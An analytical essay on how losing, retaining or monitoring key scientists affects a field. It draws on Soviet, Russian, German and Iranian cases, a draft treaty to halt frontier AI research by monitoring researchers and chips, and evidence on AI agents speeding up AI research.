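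It is hard to prove that plants fell into the three groups by luck, but the groups had similar output, productivity and staff before the transfers, and their output had been following the same trend. Plants in a command economy had reasons to misreport their production, but Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that other steel producers checked. They also note that after the split Chinese officials had more reason to understate the benefits of Soviet help than to inflate them. In a wider group of industries, companies that had received training still had 52.0% higher value added between 1998 and 2013 than those that had received only machinery.

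For a government thinking of withdrawing its specialists, the main lesson is that the effect depends on timing. The recall did lasting damage to plants that the experts had not yet reached, but plants where they had finished teaching kept pulling ahead for decades after they left. Giorcelli and Li could not measure the effect of half-finished training, because the nine plants where the recall interrupted it had already received 32 to 35 of the planned 36 months and so counted as trained. They also could not measure the effect of know-how alone, because no plant received the training without the machines.

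The study also provides some of the best evidence that tacit knowledge can stay in one place for a very long time. Giorcelli and Li found no sign that trained engineers moved from plants like Baotou to plants that had missed out, like Tangshan. These engineers were scarce, and their own plants needed them. The benefits did reach the trained plants' suppliers and customers. Knowledge would presumably spread much faster in China's AI industry, where about thirty people can leave ByteDance for Tencent in a year.

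### A weapons workforce without wages

Soviet weapons scientists had worked under tight control, much of which disappeared after 1991. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes the fear at the time that people who understood nuclear, chemical or biological weapons could now go to any country that would have them, just as their salaries were collapsing and research money was running out. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, worried about poverty and low morale among people with access to vital weapons information.

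Some specialists did try to sell their expertise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes Igor Domaradskij, a former director at Obolensk, one of the main Soviet biological weapons institutes. By his own account, he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia.

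The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Institutes proposed civilian research projects, foreign governments chose which ones to fund, and the centre paid the scientists directly. Eligibility depended mainly on past work, and scientists didn't have to prove that they were likely to defect. Sponsors expected at least half of a project's team to be scientists and engineers with weapons experience, especially in missiles or nuclear, chemical and biological arms.

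During its two decades in Moscow, the centre supported tens of thousands of people and spent hundreds of millions of dollars, or roughly $10,000 a person, often spread over several years. This was a useful supplement when a Russian physicist might earn less than $100 a month, but it was too little to live on in California. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

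### One in five would consider it

The best evidence of the scientists' own intentions is a survey by Ball and Gerber (2005), reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They asked about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists with skills relevant to weapons of mass destruction whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. One in five said they would. Ball and Gerber still judged the Western assistance programmes a success overall.

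If a fifth of, say, 20,000 specialists would consider going abroad, that would be 4,000 people, but far fewer are known to have gone. Most presumably never received an offer. Others would have had to leave their families, learn a new language or get past the Russian security services. But some respondents probably hid their willingness from an interviewer, so the true share could have been higher than a fifth.

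It is also hard to know how much of the programmes' apparent success came from the money. Scientists who apply for Western grants may already like the West more than colleagues who don't, and may have better prospects at home. A survey that doesn't adjust for these differences will overstate the grants' effect on loyalty.

### Did the payments buy anything?

One criticism is that much of the money went to people who posed no risk. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined a similar programme run by the US Energy Department and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed weapons experience. Officials at some institutes also told its auditors that the money helped them recruit younger scientists, so a programme meant to manage the old weapons workforce was also helping to maintain the institutes.

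The reply is that sponsors could not tell who was dangerous. A technician or a retired administrator with the right files might be more useful to a foreign buyer than a famous physicist, as Khan's career suggests. Paying a whole team wastes some money on harmless people, but it avoids the errors of a short list. An unnecessary grant also leaves a harmless person much better off than an unnecessary travel ban would.

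A grant also doesn't stop anyone from selling secrets on the side. The National Academies warned that "one or two" people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, and that hostile governments could also get information from scientists on trips abroad or over the internet. They thought the Moscow centre could weaken the incentive to sell but could not by itself prevent determined espionage. A payment that keeps 99% of specialists honest works very well if a rival needs a whole team, but it may achieve very little if one person can pass on the secret.

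The payments also did not stop foreigners from training in Russia, the gap Carrigan pointed out. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had warned of the same problem, citing a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the course in July 1998 on national security grounds.

Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Schweitzer had been the Moscow centre's first executive director, so he had some reason to think well of it. But his account suggests that for most specialists the realistic alternative to a grant was work of this kind, and that many would have stayed in Russia without one.

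The small number of defections could mean that the aid programme worked or that the threat was exaggerated, and there is no similar country that went without aid to compare. The count of defectors is also incomplete. Issues in Science and Technology cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

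I think the payments probably reduced a modest risk. Their annual cost was tiny compared with a defence budget, so preventing even one or two serious transfers would have justified it. The evidence is too weak to show that the payments prevented any.

### The price of keeping everyone

In the waiting-time model, a payment that makes everyone 10% less likely to carry a method to a rival has the same effect as completely restricting a tenth of the holders. With 300 holders, that is equivalent to restricting the thirty people on the list, but nobody has to draw up a list. If the payment halved everyone's rate, the expected wait would rise from 52 days to 91. For the rare method with five holders, it would rise from 5 years to about 6.7.

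AI specialists would be much more expensive to keep this way. The Moscow centre could compete for specialists by offering a few thousand dollars because their other options were so bad. Chinese AI start-ups reportedly pay about $1.39 million a year to keep leading engineers. Paying that to each of the roughly 270 researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's V4 paper would cost about $375 million a year, and that covers only one company. Most of them would surely accept less, but a government would be bidding against Meta and ByteDance, and a rival that wanted only three of them could outbid it.

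## What happens to a field when leading scientists are lost

The Soviet recall took teachers, blueprints and equipment away from China all at once, so it can't show how much a single leading scientist matters. For a better test, some economists compare scientists whose eminent colleague died suddenly with similar scientists whose colleague lived. Others use the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish professors, which removed many professors from some university departments and none from others. Neither the deaths nor the dismissals depended on how well the research was going, so the losses probably caused the changes that followed.

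These studies show how much a group depends on its best people and how much another country gains by receiving them. A travel ban is supposed to prevent that gain, but the studies don't measure the effect of bans, since a scientist who can't leave the country can still work there.

### When a co-author dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly. Their co-authors' publication output, weighted by how often each journal's articles are cited, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down.

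The 112 stars all died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research, according to the working-paper version by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008). They came from roughly the top 5% of the profession, judged by grants, citations, patents, prizes and similar honours. The three economists matched the dead stars' co-authors with living stars' co-authors who were at a similar career stage and had published at a similar rate. They then compared how each group's output changed, which removes the effects of ageing and of the general growth in publishing.

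The gap took three to four years to become statistically clear and never closed. The delay makes sense because the co-authors still had the star's last ideas to work through and grants that ran for several years.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, though they describe their evidence for this as circumstantial. The loss was especially large, at 12.2%, among the quarter of co-authors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's, while working at the same institution made no difference. The loss of the star's labor alone does not seem to explain the decline, because co-authors also published fewer papers that didn't involve the star, and the closest and most recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the others. Losing the star's help with funding also seems an unlikely explanation, because co-authors of stars with ties to grant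 panels lost no more than anyone else.

The average star had 47 co-authors. If each lost 5% to 8% of their output, the combined loss equaled the full output of two to four co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The true figure may be higher, because the study covers only medical school faculty and leaves out the students and junior researchers in the star's laboratory. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary scientists. Co-authors of the most cited stars lost more output than co-authors of other stars, so the death of a less distinguished scientist would probably do less harm.

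### Outsiders move in

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole fields instead of the people around the star. Their sample included 452 deaths, some after long illnesses. For each star, they took recent papers with the star as senior author and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic. They then compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose star was alive.

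In the subfields that lost a star, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Both can be true because they are different people, and the outsiders were by far the larger group:

| | Share of the subfield's papers before the death | Change | Effect on the subfield's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3% |
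| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7% |

The two effects add up to a rise of about 5%, close to the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. All these counts exclude the star's own papers, so they measure how other people responded to the death, not whether the subfield produced more than it would have with the star alive.

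The 20.7% decline is also much larger than the 5% to 8% in the earlier study. That study counted all of a co-author's papers, while this one counts only those in the deceased scientist's subfield, so some co-authors probably moved to other topics.

The number of newcomers' papers among the most cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number of their weakly cited papers did not increase. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from outside it. Their total output didn't rise, however, so they were writing these papers instead of others.

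Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had not entered earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Few stars held positions that would have let them block rivals, as only three of the 452 had recently sat on panels awarding federal health grants and only three had edited journals. Entry was strongest where the star had been most eminent and weaker where the star's former collaborators controlled more of the funding, but these are only correlations.

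When a field lost a star scientist, people with no personal connection to the star took up the same questions and wrote some of the most influential papers on them. This is discouraging for a government that hopes to slow a rival by withholding a famous researcher. But most of these people were experienced scientists, and they could all read everything the star had published.

### Dismissed professors and bombed laboratories

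In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some science departments lost many people and others lost none. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings and missed others. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) used these two events to compare the value of people with that of buildings and equipment.

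Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments recovered in the long run, but those that had lost scientists did not.

Losing a star scientist reduced output much more than losing an ordinary one, which Waldinger links to stars' ability to attract other good scientists. This difference is good evidence that the best scientists mattered most individually. They may not have accounted for most of the total harm, though, because the government dismissed many more ordinary scientists, and the smaller losses from their dismissals add up.

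Among the scientists who stayed behind, only those who lost co-authors seem to have become less productive. Waldinger's thesis, *Education and mobility*, reports no effect from losing good colleagues in the same department or speciality, but a scientist who lost a co-author of average quality became about 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. These estimates come from an early version of the research, so they deserve less weight than the others, but they are in the same direction as those from the American deaths.

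A department could decline for decades even if its remaining professors worked as well as ever, because it lost the papers its former professors would have written and found it harder to recruit good successors without them. Its doctoral students also suffered. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studied the expulsion of mathematics professors and found that a rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality made doctoral students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal. The effects of teaching take time to appear in a count of papers, so a study of the first few years would miss much of this loss.

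The dismissals show what a country loses by driving scientists out better than they show what the world loses, because many of the professors went on working abroad. Science in the 1930s also needed less expensive equipment than many fields do now. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output. Where equipment is hard to replace, losing it can do as much damage as losing people.

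### What America gained

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, measured how the dismissals affected invention in the United States. They studied chemistry, where inventors rely heavily on patents, and compared the research fields of chemists who fled to the United States with those of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. It remained higher into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

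The émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in America, which would make them look more influential than they were. Moser and colleagues therefore also predicted the émigrés' fields from the work that dismissed chemists had done before 1933, when few could have been planning an American career. They still found a substantial increase.

Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields. In *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014), Moser explains that the patent histories of more than 500,000 inventors showed that the émigrés attracted new researchers but did not make those already there more productive. In the waiting-time model, each arrival increased n, the number of people who held the knowledge, and many of the new holders had never been under German control.

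This is some of the best evidence for keeping leading scientists from a rival, but it also suggests the gain may be limited. If the 31% is right, American inventors would still have produced about three-quarters as many patents in these fields without the émigrés. The loss to the country as a whole might have been smaller still, since the Americans who entered the émigrés' fields might otherwise have patented something else. But patent counts leave out classified work, which included much of wartime physics and the atomic bomb research to which émigré physicists made major contributions.

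### The killing of Iran's nuclear scientists

Most analysts think Israel killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Fakhrizadeh had led the organised nuclear weapons programme that Iran halted in 2003. Israel killed more scientists when it openly attacked Iran in June 2025. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died.

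Zarka claimed that losing the whole group had set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by several years. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had earlier told the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman that the first killings had a great effect on the programme. Both men may have seen intelligence that outsiders haven't, but they served governments that wanted to stop Iran, and neither published evidence for his claim.

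Other experts expected a shorter or less certain delay. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, told the Associated Press that less qualified people could take over and would eventually finish the work. Several of the scientists killed in 2025 had taught at universities in Tehran, so they had probably trained some of their possible replacements. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said nobody could disinvent what Iran had learned.

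Iran had also documented much of its earlier weapons work. In 2018 Israeli agents took tens of thousands of pages of these records from a warehouse in Tehran. Presumably Iran still has copies of some of them, or people who remember their contents. A new team could use such records to avoid repeating old experiments, although MacKenzie and Spinardi's study of nuclear weapons suggests that the team would also have to learn things that aren't in the files.

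It's impossible to say how much delay the deaths alone caused. In June 2025, Israel and the United States also struck enrichment plants and other nuclear sites. Early American estimates of the total setback, which mainly concerned damage to facilities, ranged from a few months to about two years. The earlier killings coincided with sanctions and with Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Iran roughly doubled its number of installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013, so the killings did not stop enrichment. But some of the dead were reportedly experts in weapons design, where progress is hard for outsiders to observe.

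The killings may have pushed Iran forward in other ways. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring uranium to be enriched to a higher level, and production began the next month. Iran suspended cooperation with the nuclear inspectors after the June 2025 attack, making its nuclear progress harder to measure. Zarka thought fear would discourage people from joining a future weapons programme. It might, but it could also make Iran's leaders more determined to have one.

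There are serious legal objections to killing scientists. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said after Fakhrizadeh's death that a targeted killing outside an armed conflict violates human rights law. During a war, civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross generally does not count weapons research as direct participation. Some experts it consulted thought there might be an exception for people whose knowledge could decide a war, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. To apply that exception, governments would have to identify who is essential, and they have often judged this badly.

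Israel argued that it faced an imminent threat to its existence. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had assessed in March 2025 that it was not building one. Even people who accept Israel's view of the danger may object to killing scientists at home, where relatives and neighbours died with some of them. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst, asked where such a policy would stop, and whether physics students would be next. A requirement to get approval for travel, unlike a killing, can be reversed if officials impose it on the wrong person.

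### From small laboratories to AI companies

The papers that Azoulay and colleagues used to define their subfields had an average of four authors. DeepSeek's V4 paper listed about 270 researchers and engineers. In a team that size, someone else is more likely to have worked on the same problem as the person who leaves, so the loss should usually be smaller, except when that person has a rare speciality. This is consistent with the American companies that lost senior AI researchers and stayed competitive.

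When a researcher leaves an AI company, the code, training data and records of failed experiments stay behind. Former colleagues can run the code even if they don't fully understand why its author wrote it that way. The new employer gets only what the researcher remembers, unless the researcher steals files. The old employer may therefore lose little, while a rival that lacks its code still gains a lot from the researcher's judgement about what to build.

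Published methods also reach outsiders much faster in AI than in most biomedical research, because AI researchers usually post papers without waiting for a journal. Even methods that companies keep secret go out of date quickly. In the life sciences, the effect of losing a star scientist's ideas took three to four years to show clearly. By then, an AI company would have replaced its models several times.

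The need for computing power makes it harder to predict who would take over from a lost AI researcher. Outsiders could enter a dead biologist's field with a new idea and a grant, but training a frontier AI model takes thousands of expensive chips. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to be more likely to take over where research depends on scarce equipment, because they already have access to it. In subfields with many clinical trials, which also need a lot of money and organisation, they found effects about the same size as elsewhere, though the estimates were imprecise. They warn that their findings may not apply to industrial research.

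A shortage of chips could also limit what a rival gains from hiring someone. German chemists arrived in a country with good universities and a large chemical industry. An AI researcher who joins a company with too few chips can't run large experiments, but can still help it use its chips better, and may be especially valuable for that reason.

Most of the stars in the two studies of deaths qualified because of grants, citations, patents or honours accumulated over a career, and the typical star in both samples was about 60 at death. Many of the people building AI models are decades younger, so governments drawing up lists of AI researchers may have to choose whom to restrict long before such a record exists.

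## A proposal to monitor AI researchers under an international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three co-authors, would have the United States, China and as many other countries as possible stop much of their AI research, to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. Scher and his co-authors think such an AI could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe. The halt might last for decades, and inspectors would keep track of thousands of researchers to check that they were complying.

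### What researchers would have to stop doing

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the estimated total for DeepSeek's R1. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. This would cut its training time on sixteen H100s, which no inspector would be monitoring, from about two years to about a week. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the co-authors, gives estimates of the yearly factor that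 range from three to 60. At 60, the same change would take a little over a year.

The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Article VIII covers four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across many separate sites, which could help developers avoid the monitored facilities;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
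- better designs for AI chips.

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. A new international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision, and could change those decisions later. Countries would also have to stop people from teaching, publishing, funding or supervising banned research. Unlike a travel ban, these restrictions would apply to researchers who never left their own country.

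Article IX sets out how to check compliance with the research restrictions. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explained the rules to them and punished violations. The agency would also give them a secure way to report banned discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work on something similar. They would track where these people work, and would place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Neither article requires researchers to get permission to travel.

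### From a few hundred people to tens of millions

The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on who could meaningfully advance AI capabilities. Scher and his co-authors give five estimates, and the table adds a rough idea of what interviewing each group would involve.

| Group | Estimate | What it rests on | Inspectors needed | Honest people flagged per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
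| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | A common belief and one executive's guess | 10 | 5 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models | 100 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given | 1,400 | 700 |
| Employees of the main hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Users of software sites and students of an online course | 400,000 | 200,000 |

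The last two columns use invented numbers. In this example, everyone has two interviews a year, each interview takes two inspectors one day, and an inspector works 200 days a year, so one inspector can cover 50 people. The interviews wrongly raise suspicions about 1% of honest people. The calculation uses 500 people for the first group and 20 million for the last.

The smallest estimate has the least evidence, although it matters most to anyone hoping to control key personnel. It relies on a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget. Luan was judging who could lead a project, and someone he would not trust with that budget might still teach a rival a great deal.

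The figure of 5,000 is better. It is nearly double the 2,708 names credited on GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish less about their staff. The total could be too high because the lists include some data labellers and business staff, as in DeepSeek's case, or too low because each list covers only one of a company's models.

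The ten hardware companies have 896,000 employees in total. More than half work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones and many other things. Scher and his co-authors suspect that only a few thousand researchers are crucial. They suggest monitoring the companies rather than individual researchers, because making advanced chips takes so many specialised suppliers that a small group of rogue engineers would struggle to do it alone.

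Monitoring the 5,000 looks practical, because their employers know who they are and the work would take only a hundred inspectors. But monitoring only this group would miss academics, people at small start-ups and staff who had recently resigned. Adding everyone who attends the main conferences would cover many of them, but it would also bring in students who use AI to read X-rays and have never seen a large training run. Inspectors would have to investigate 700 innocent people after every round. Monitoring everyone with the basic skills would take a staff the size of a large army, and the people watched mostly couldn't help build a frontier model.

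An interview is a much smaller burden than a travel ban, so inspectors can include people who turn out not to matter. They therefore have less need to rank individuals correctly, which nobody could do reliably from DeepSeek's author lists.

### Interviews, rewards and resident auditors

Scher's June 2026 paper describes 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying research restrictions. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Many of his suggestions have precedents, though some precedents fit AI research better than others.

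The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could send an observer to interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. That would protect the researcher, but if the same government were running a secret project, its observer would also discourage honest answers.

Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an example of whistleblower rewards. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would not pay a fine, so somebody else would have to fund the reward. Scher and his co-authors also worry that a country might see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it.

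The draft agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel documents, and forbids governments from punishing them by restricting their movement. One precedent is a 1992 American law that set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists in weapons and other high-technology fields. China's travel approval requirements for AI executives and their relatives could make asylum much harder to accept. A government that wanted whistleblowers in a rival country to come forward would have a reason to oppose such controls there.

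Resident auditors have a long history in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978. But researchers, unlike reactors, can think about a banned algorithm at home, so Scher also considers putting monitoring software on work computers and having staff work in secure offices where they can't bring personal devices. He considers lie detectors too, but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

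Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If m people know about a secret project and each has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p at 1%, a project of 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure within a year, and a project of ten has about a 10% chance. Extra people who know the secret therefore help the inspectors, whereas in the waiting-time model they helped the rival. These chances assume that people decide independently, but staff at a military laboratory might not if they all feared the same punishment.

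### The guess that nearly everyone would stop

Scher expects the law itself to deter much of the research, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and investors would leave a field that had become illegal. He guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

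The treaty's chip limits would stay effective much longer if he is right. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the hundredfold reduction in computing would take about 42 years at 10% of today's effort, instead of a little over four. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so progress might fall less than effort does. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the reduction would take about 13 years.

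The tenth of the field that kept going would also be unrepresentative. Some would be amateurs with little chance of success, but a government running a secret programme could recruit experienced researchers and give them chips. Barnett thinks other countries might notice if well-known researchers disappeared from view to join one, because fairly few people can advance the frontier.

### If researchers move abroad

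Researchers could also move to a country that hasn't signed, and Barnett warns that regular interviews would stop working if that country refused to cooperate. If 1% of the 5,000 company staff moved, that would be 50 people, more than a third of the number Luan would trust with a large budget. Inspectors who tracked their employment would know they had left, but might not know what they were doing.

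The treaty deals with such a country mainly by denying it the other things it needs. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them. They could also impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities. Fifty AI researchers without chips would be in a much worse position than Qian, Khan or Liang.

Researchers could still get a lot done. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that about half of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s. One of them, the transformer, is the design that nearly all large language models use, and it came from experiments on one machine with eight much older chips. The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so experiments of this size would not require smuggled chips.

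These estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and whatever closed companies discovered but didn't publish. Researchers with few chips would also use them more carefully, so they could need less than the published totals. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

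A secret group would probably also need a big cluster to make full use of a discovery. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Anyone who secretly found a better algorithm would then risk exposure by using it on a large scale.

### Should governments watch people or chips?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are a particularly good point of control because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable. In other words, officials can find them, keep them from someone and count them. A small number of companies also control the supply. Researchers are worse on each count:

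| | Chips | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding them | A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, but a group of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find | Employers know who works for them, but not what they think about at home |
| Keeping them from a rival | A seller can refuse an order, and inspectors can switch a chip off | A researcher can teach a method to others and still know it |
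| Measuring them | The number and speed of the chips give a fair idea of what they can do | Outsiders can't easily tell who is essential |
| Controlling the supply | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | Universities and companies in many countries train researchers |

Inspectors can also shut down a data centre for a year without violating anyone's rights. If a government has to choose between targeting chips and targeting researchers, chips are the better target.

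People are more useful as sources of information. An engineer who has worked in a secret building could tell inspectors about it, which they could not learn by monitoring chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to be effective, partly because they could help check many different claims. They preferred tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding hidden data centres. Interviews could help find the chips that tracking had missed.

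### What it would cost in freedom

Scher and his co-authors accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse a system for tracking researchers. They argue that a company or government with sole control of a superintelligent AI would be a greater threat to freedom. They propose narrow powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use their powers. Scher's later paper lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the dangers.

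Academic freedom would suffer even if nobody abused the system. Scher's options include making researchers in sensitive fields register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. Researchers would often be unsure whether their work was covered, because a better way to train a model on medical scans may also work for a general-purpose model. They would have good reason to avoid any work that might be covered, especially since officials could change the definition halfway through a project.

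American courts have not settled whether the government can restrict ideas that private citizens develop on their own. US law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would affect many more people than nuclear secrecy does, and much of the knowledge is already public.

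The interviews could frighten some researchers. A scientist who had left China for political reasons might have to answer questions from Chinese officials. Many academics of Chinese descent in America already felt unsafe after the China Initiative. People who had given up AI altogether would also stay under observation, because Article IX covers anyone who used to work on restricted topics. Scher and his co-authors also suggest that countries might explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

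Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous the research is. Scher and his co-authors think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would see the treaty as a huge and needless restriction on science. Someone whose estimate falls in between might accept chip limits and whistleblower protection but not interviews by foreign officials. A government could give displaced researchers less reason to resent or evade the ban by offering them other work, as the Moscow science centre did for weapons specialists.

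### When AI does some of the research

All these ways of monitoring people depend on AI research still needing human researchers. In 2026 it does, but they do less of the routine work than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, while stressing that no system can yet design and build its successor alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its main codebase, and that engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

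Research has not become eight times faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that people now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest steps limit the benefit of speeding up the others. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole process speeds up by

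speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / 8)

The result is below two if coding was less than about 57% of the work. Even instant coding would then make the whole process at most about 2.3 times as fast. The calculation is rough because eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still set priorities, decided which results to pursue, and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

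The best independent test found the same division between engineering and judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

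The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents started with ideas much like the original researchers' but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

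This evidence is limited because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. Still, the results suggest that in mid-2026 an experienced researcher's ability to choose a question and recognise a dead end was harder to replace than the ability to write code.

### Know-how in a file

Some tacit knowledge may already be moving from people into software. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main technical help channels. Attendance also fell at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI staff say that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's internal systems. Agents can give newcomers some of the help that used to require a colleague who had seen the problem before.

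Unlike a human colleague, a model can be in many places at once. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training creates many copies of a model, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. A thief who took only the model would lack some of what makes it useful inside the company, such as the code and records it can consult. But a rival that also had those files might no longer need to hire several of the engineers who wrote them.

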